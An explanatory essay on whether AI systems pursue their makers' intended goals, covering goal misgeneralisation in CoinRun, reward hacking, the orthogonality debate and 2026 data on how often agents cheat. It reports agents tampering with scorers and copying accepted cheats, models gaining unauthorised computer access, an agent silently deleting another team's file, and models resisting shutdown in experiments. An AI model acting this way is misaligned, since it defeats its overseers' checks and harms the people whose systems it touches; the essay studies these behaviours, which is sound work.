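Like move 37, the map puzzled experts before they understood it. But whereas it took years of later analysis to settle whether move 37 was good, a person could check the map by doing the arithmetic, even if they completely distrusted Fable and didn't know what goal it was pursuing. The example is therefore reassuring about strange methods, but it is no evidence about Fable's goals. Most of what people ask of language models, such as advice on a job offer, can't be checked this way.

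### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many computer-generated levels, rewarding it for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere after training, the agent still avoided obstacles and jumped gaps as skilfully as before, but it typically ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

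The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. The reward contained no mistake, since the system received it only for getting the coin. But during training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" produced the same behaviour and reward, so nothing in the training favoured the intended goal.

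An observer could not have told which goal the agent had learned, because every training level fitted both goals equally well. The agent's style did not reveal the problem either, because most people play such games by running to the right and jumping over things. CoinRun therefore shows that a system can use familiar methods without having the goal its makers intended.

The CoinRun agent moved without searching ahead. An engine like AlphaZero, given the game's rules, could have searched both routes and found that only the coin earned a reward, provided the coin was close enough for the search to reach. The failure is therefore more worrying for a trained network that acts on its own than for one inside a game engine.

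Language models can have a subtler form of the same problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) start from the coin example and ask whether a model pursues what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader will reward. They point out that the two look identical whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

The researchers trained a model on invented documents until it believed that the grader favoured one kind of behaviour while users or developers wanted another. They then measured how often the model behaved as each party preferred. Apollo Research, where most of the team works, reports that for an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33% in the ordinary model and 86% in a version that researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack.

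The team also tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They conclude that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to seek reward as training proceeds. A reward-seeking model can appear well-behaved for as long as it believes good behaviour will be rewarded.

### Four combinations

Method and goal can combine in four ways, and each has a real example.

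| | Intended goal | Alien goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods | AlphaZero playing a standard opening | The CoinRun agent running to the right |
| Strange methods | AlphaGo playing move 37 | A boat-racing agent going round in circles |

OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game. The agent found that it could collect points indefinitely by circling through the same few targets, and it never finished the race. Its objective was as exact as AlphaGo's, and the game computed it without error. But an exact objective helps only when it measures what people care about, and the designers wanted the boat to win races, for which points were only a proxy.

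All four combinations exist, which fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that cannot hold a very complicated goal.

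Game engines illustrate the thesis on a small scale. The researchers behind SAI, a Go engine that can play for a larger margin, changed its goal without changing its networks. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung uses reinforcement learning to argue more generally that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, including ones that make no sense as a human purpose.

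Some philosophers object that skill at reasoning should extend to moral reasoning, so a very intelligent system could see that its goal was not worth pursuing. Dung replies that understanding a moral argument does not supply a motive to act on it. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips could write an excellent ethics paper without changing that goal. He admits it is an open question whether developers could train the broad skills of a superintelligence with just any reward, since experience so far comes from narrower systems.

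The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not an estimate of how often training produces an alien goal. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that giving a system a goal that respects people is easy. He adds that a system's behaviour would be predictable in outline if its designers were competent enough to make it pursue the goal they chose. This is largely true of game engines. The dispute about more general systems is whether anyone can make them pursue a chosen goal.

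### Where the fear of alien drives comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the nonprofit MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can use current methods to give an AI the goal they intend. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary, they argue that current training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour, that such a system would most want a world containing almost nothing that people value, and that a superintelligent one could take over the world and get what it wants.

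Their argument for the first step is based on how training works. MIRI says developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well, whatever internal drives produce that behaviour. The standard comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

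The book's argument for alien drives does not depend on strange play. It would be just as strong if AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol using only textbook moves, and the CoinRun agent, whose play was ordinary, supports it better than move 37 does. So showing that AlphaGo had unhuman methods and an intended goal does not refute the book's argument. It refutes only the bad argument that strange play is evidence of alien drives.

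MIRI maintains that training on even a very exact and simple target does not generally produce a system that aims at that target. AlphaZero is an apparent counterexample because it was trained simply to win and does so, but much of the credit belongs to its search, which uses the real rules. The networks inside such engines do pick up proxies. Leela's policy network, for example, ranked safe moves above winning sacrifices that Leela's own evaluation rated higher. The games therefore fit MIRI's view of the network better than its view of the whole system. A language model usually acts without a search that can check its actions against the true goal, so the success of a whole engine is a poor guide to how such a model will turn out.

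The comparison with evolution has weaknesses too. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that evolution could not have aimed people directly at leaving descendants, because for most of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human writing before anyone rewards them for being either, whereas AlphaZero had to discover even king safety for itself. Knowing what "honest" means does not make a model care about honesty, but it gives training an existing concept to work with.

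Carlsmith also thinks that people who worry about alignment tend to count a chatbot that threatens its users as evidence that alignment is hard, but overlook the much larger number of chatbots that behave well in situations outside their training. He adds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in experiments, they have mostly done so to pursue goals that people can easily understand, such as finishing the task. As of 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of a model going against its developers to pursue a truly strange goal.

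### Do safe motives have to be humanlike?

In the essay, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith grants that AI systems built with current techniques may well have alien motives, but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. He mainly argues that Yudkowsky and Soares set a standard that few systems need to meet. If an AI is going to reshape the whole future to suit itself, even a small flaw in what it wants could be catastrophic. But by the same reasoning, even an AI with perfect values would take over the world, because that would be the best way to bring about what it valued. Carlsmith does not want anyone to build either kind of AI.

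Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions safely. The important motives for this concern actions rather than distant results. A person who refuses to lie checks whether the sentence he is about to say is a lie, and if it is, he doesn't say it. He doesn't calculate which choice will lead to the fewest lies over a lifetime. An AI could refuse to seize power in the same way. Carlsmith sees no reason the mechanism behind the refusal must resemble a human conscience, as long as it works in the situations the system actually faces.

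A game engine's search compares moves only by the results they lead to, and the rules supply all the restraint. If a language model works without rules that strong, some of the restraint has to be in the model, and restraint is a different kind of goal from winning.

Carlsmith breaks a system's decision to go rogue into several factors. One is *ambition*, or how much the system wants the power it could gain. The others, which weigh against going rogue, are how satisfied the system would be with the best permitted option and how averse it is to the forbidden actions themselves and to the consequences of failing. A system with a messy mix of drives will probably have some ambition, but that ambition won't necessarily outweigh the other factors unless taking over is so easy that the system gives up almost nothing by trying. People can make taking over harder by limiting what the system has access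 to.

He draws a comparison with programs that recognise images. Someone can alter a photograph so that such a program misclassifies it, though a person never would, so the program evidently classifies images in a somewhat unhuman way. It can still be reliable enough to use, even on kinds of photographs it was not trained on.

KataGo shows both the appeal and the limits of this comparison. It was superhuman against ordinary opponents but lost to an adversary that searched for its weaknesses. An AI might do some of that searching itself when a useful option is forbidden. If it is a capable planner and training has taught it to reject one route to its goal, it may find a similar route that the training did not cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and does not claim to have solved it.

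He also concedes that the less humanlike a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. And he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to stop AI systems smarter than people from seeking power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on such drives could work, but he is as alarmed as they are at having to try it.

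The first concession means that strangeness can matter independently of the goal. Someone who knows that AlphaGo wants to win can predict the result without understanding the moves. When a system's goal includes limits on *how* it acts, predicting the result is not enough, because the moves themselves may be the problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were working on the tasks they had been given, so the problem could be described as an unacceptable method or an incomplete goal, but the distinction matters little to the owners of the computers.

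### From games to open-ended tasks

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach that worked in games to the rest of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience rather than from human writing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the essay back to Sutton's 2019 argument that the biggest advances in AI come from general learning methods with a lot of computing power, not from building human insight into programs.

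Their agents would learn continuously over months or years rather than in short conversations. *Learning from experience* (2026), a blog post about the essay, mentions a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep for months and adjusts its advice. The reward would come from measurable effects in the world, not from a person's opinion of whether an answer looks good. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. Silver and Sutton prefer such signals because human judges can only reward ideas they already recognise as good; a human judge would probably have marked down move 37, for example.

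*Welcome to the Era of Experience* dates the start of the new era to AlphaProof, according to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by learning from constant interaction with a proof checker. This is a favourable example because a proof checker rewards correct proofs, which are what people want from the system. If an agent were instead rewarded for the steps recorded on a user's phone, and had access to that phone, it could raise the count without the user walking at all.

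Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. Users could report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the mix of measurements in response, so that people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. This improves on a fixed formula, but reported satisfaction is another proxy, and a sufficiently capable agent could learn to influence the report. The correction also has to come in time, which is easier with a fitness plan than with an irreversible action.

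Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, less like today's language models than like MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned board games without access to their rules during its search. But he strongly disagrees that making these agents care about people is a straightforward problem with a known solution.

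In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes notes that programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This was an advantage for Go, since code can count stones perfectly. It is a drawback when the aim is something like "help this person without manipulating him", which an English speaker understands well enough but no programmer knows how to compute. A language model can at least read the English sentence. Byrnes expects that once reinforcement learning plays a larger part, goal misgeneralisation will become common again, as will failures in which a system satisfies the letter of its reward but not its intent.

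He was less worried about the models of the time. In a comment under his reply to Silver and Sutton, he suggested that o3's dishonesty came from a minor flaw in its training. If a model can learn that reaching the right answer in mathematics is good, the same method can teach it that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. He expected the large companies to fix the problem very soon, without needing new ideas.

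### How often models cheat now

Tests from December 2026 support this for some models but not for others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

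| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two lowest rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which may be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to explain that way, and it shows that training language models by reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

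It is harder to infer agents' goals from the rates. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion. Freeing space may have been the agent's only goal, or it may have failed to check who needed the file. Researchers could distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal in KataGo by giving the engine more time to search, but nobody has an equally clean test for an agent that deletes files.

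A low cheating rate is ambiguous for a different reason. A model whose goal is to do its job properly will not cheat, but neither will a model whose goal is a good mark if it suspects that cheating would lower its mark. Counting cheating runs cannot distinguish these two cases, although Højmark and colleagues' experiment could. Some cheating may also go undetected. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that runs similar tests, treats its figures as lower limits because its automated monitor can miss cases.

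Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from the worry that cheating on minor tasks predicts worse behaviour on important ones. The research on this is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews a 2025 study in which Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Three changes to the training prevented this. When other researchers repeated the experiment with open models, the cheating appeared reliably but the wider misbehaviour did not.

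Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. So a score that only approximates what people want can still improve a model's behaviour, even in situations the score didn't cover.

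How often a model cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, with no teammate's work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Testing a model alone may therefore poorly predict how often it will cheat in a team.
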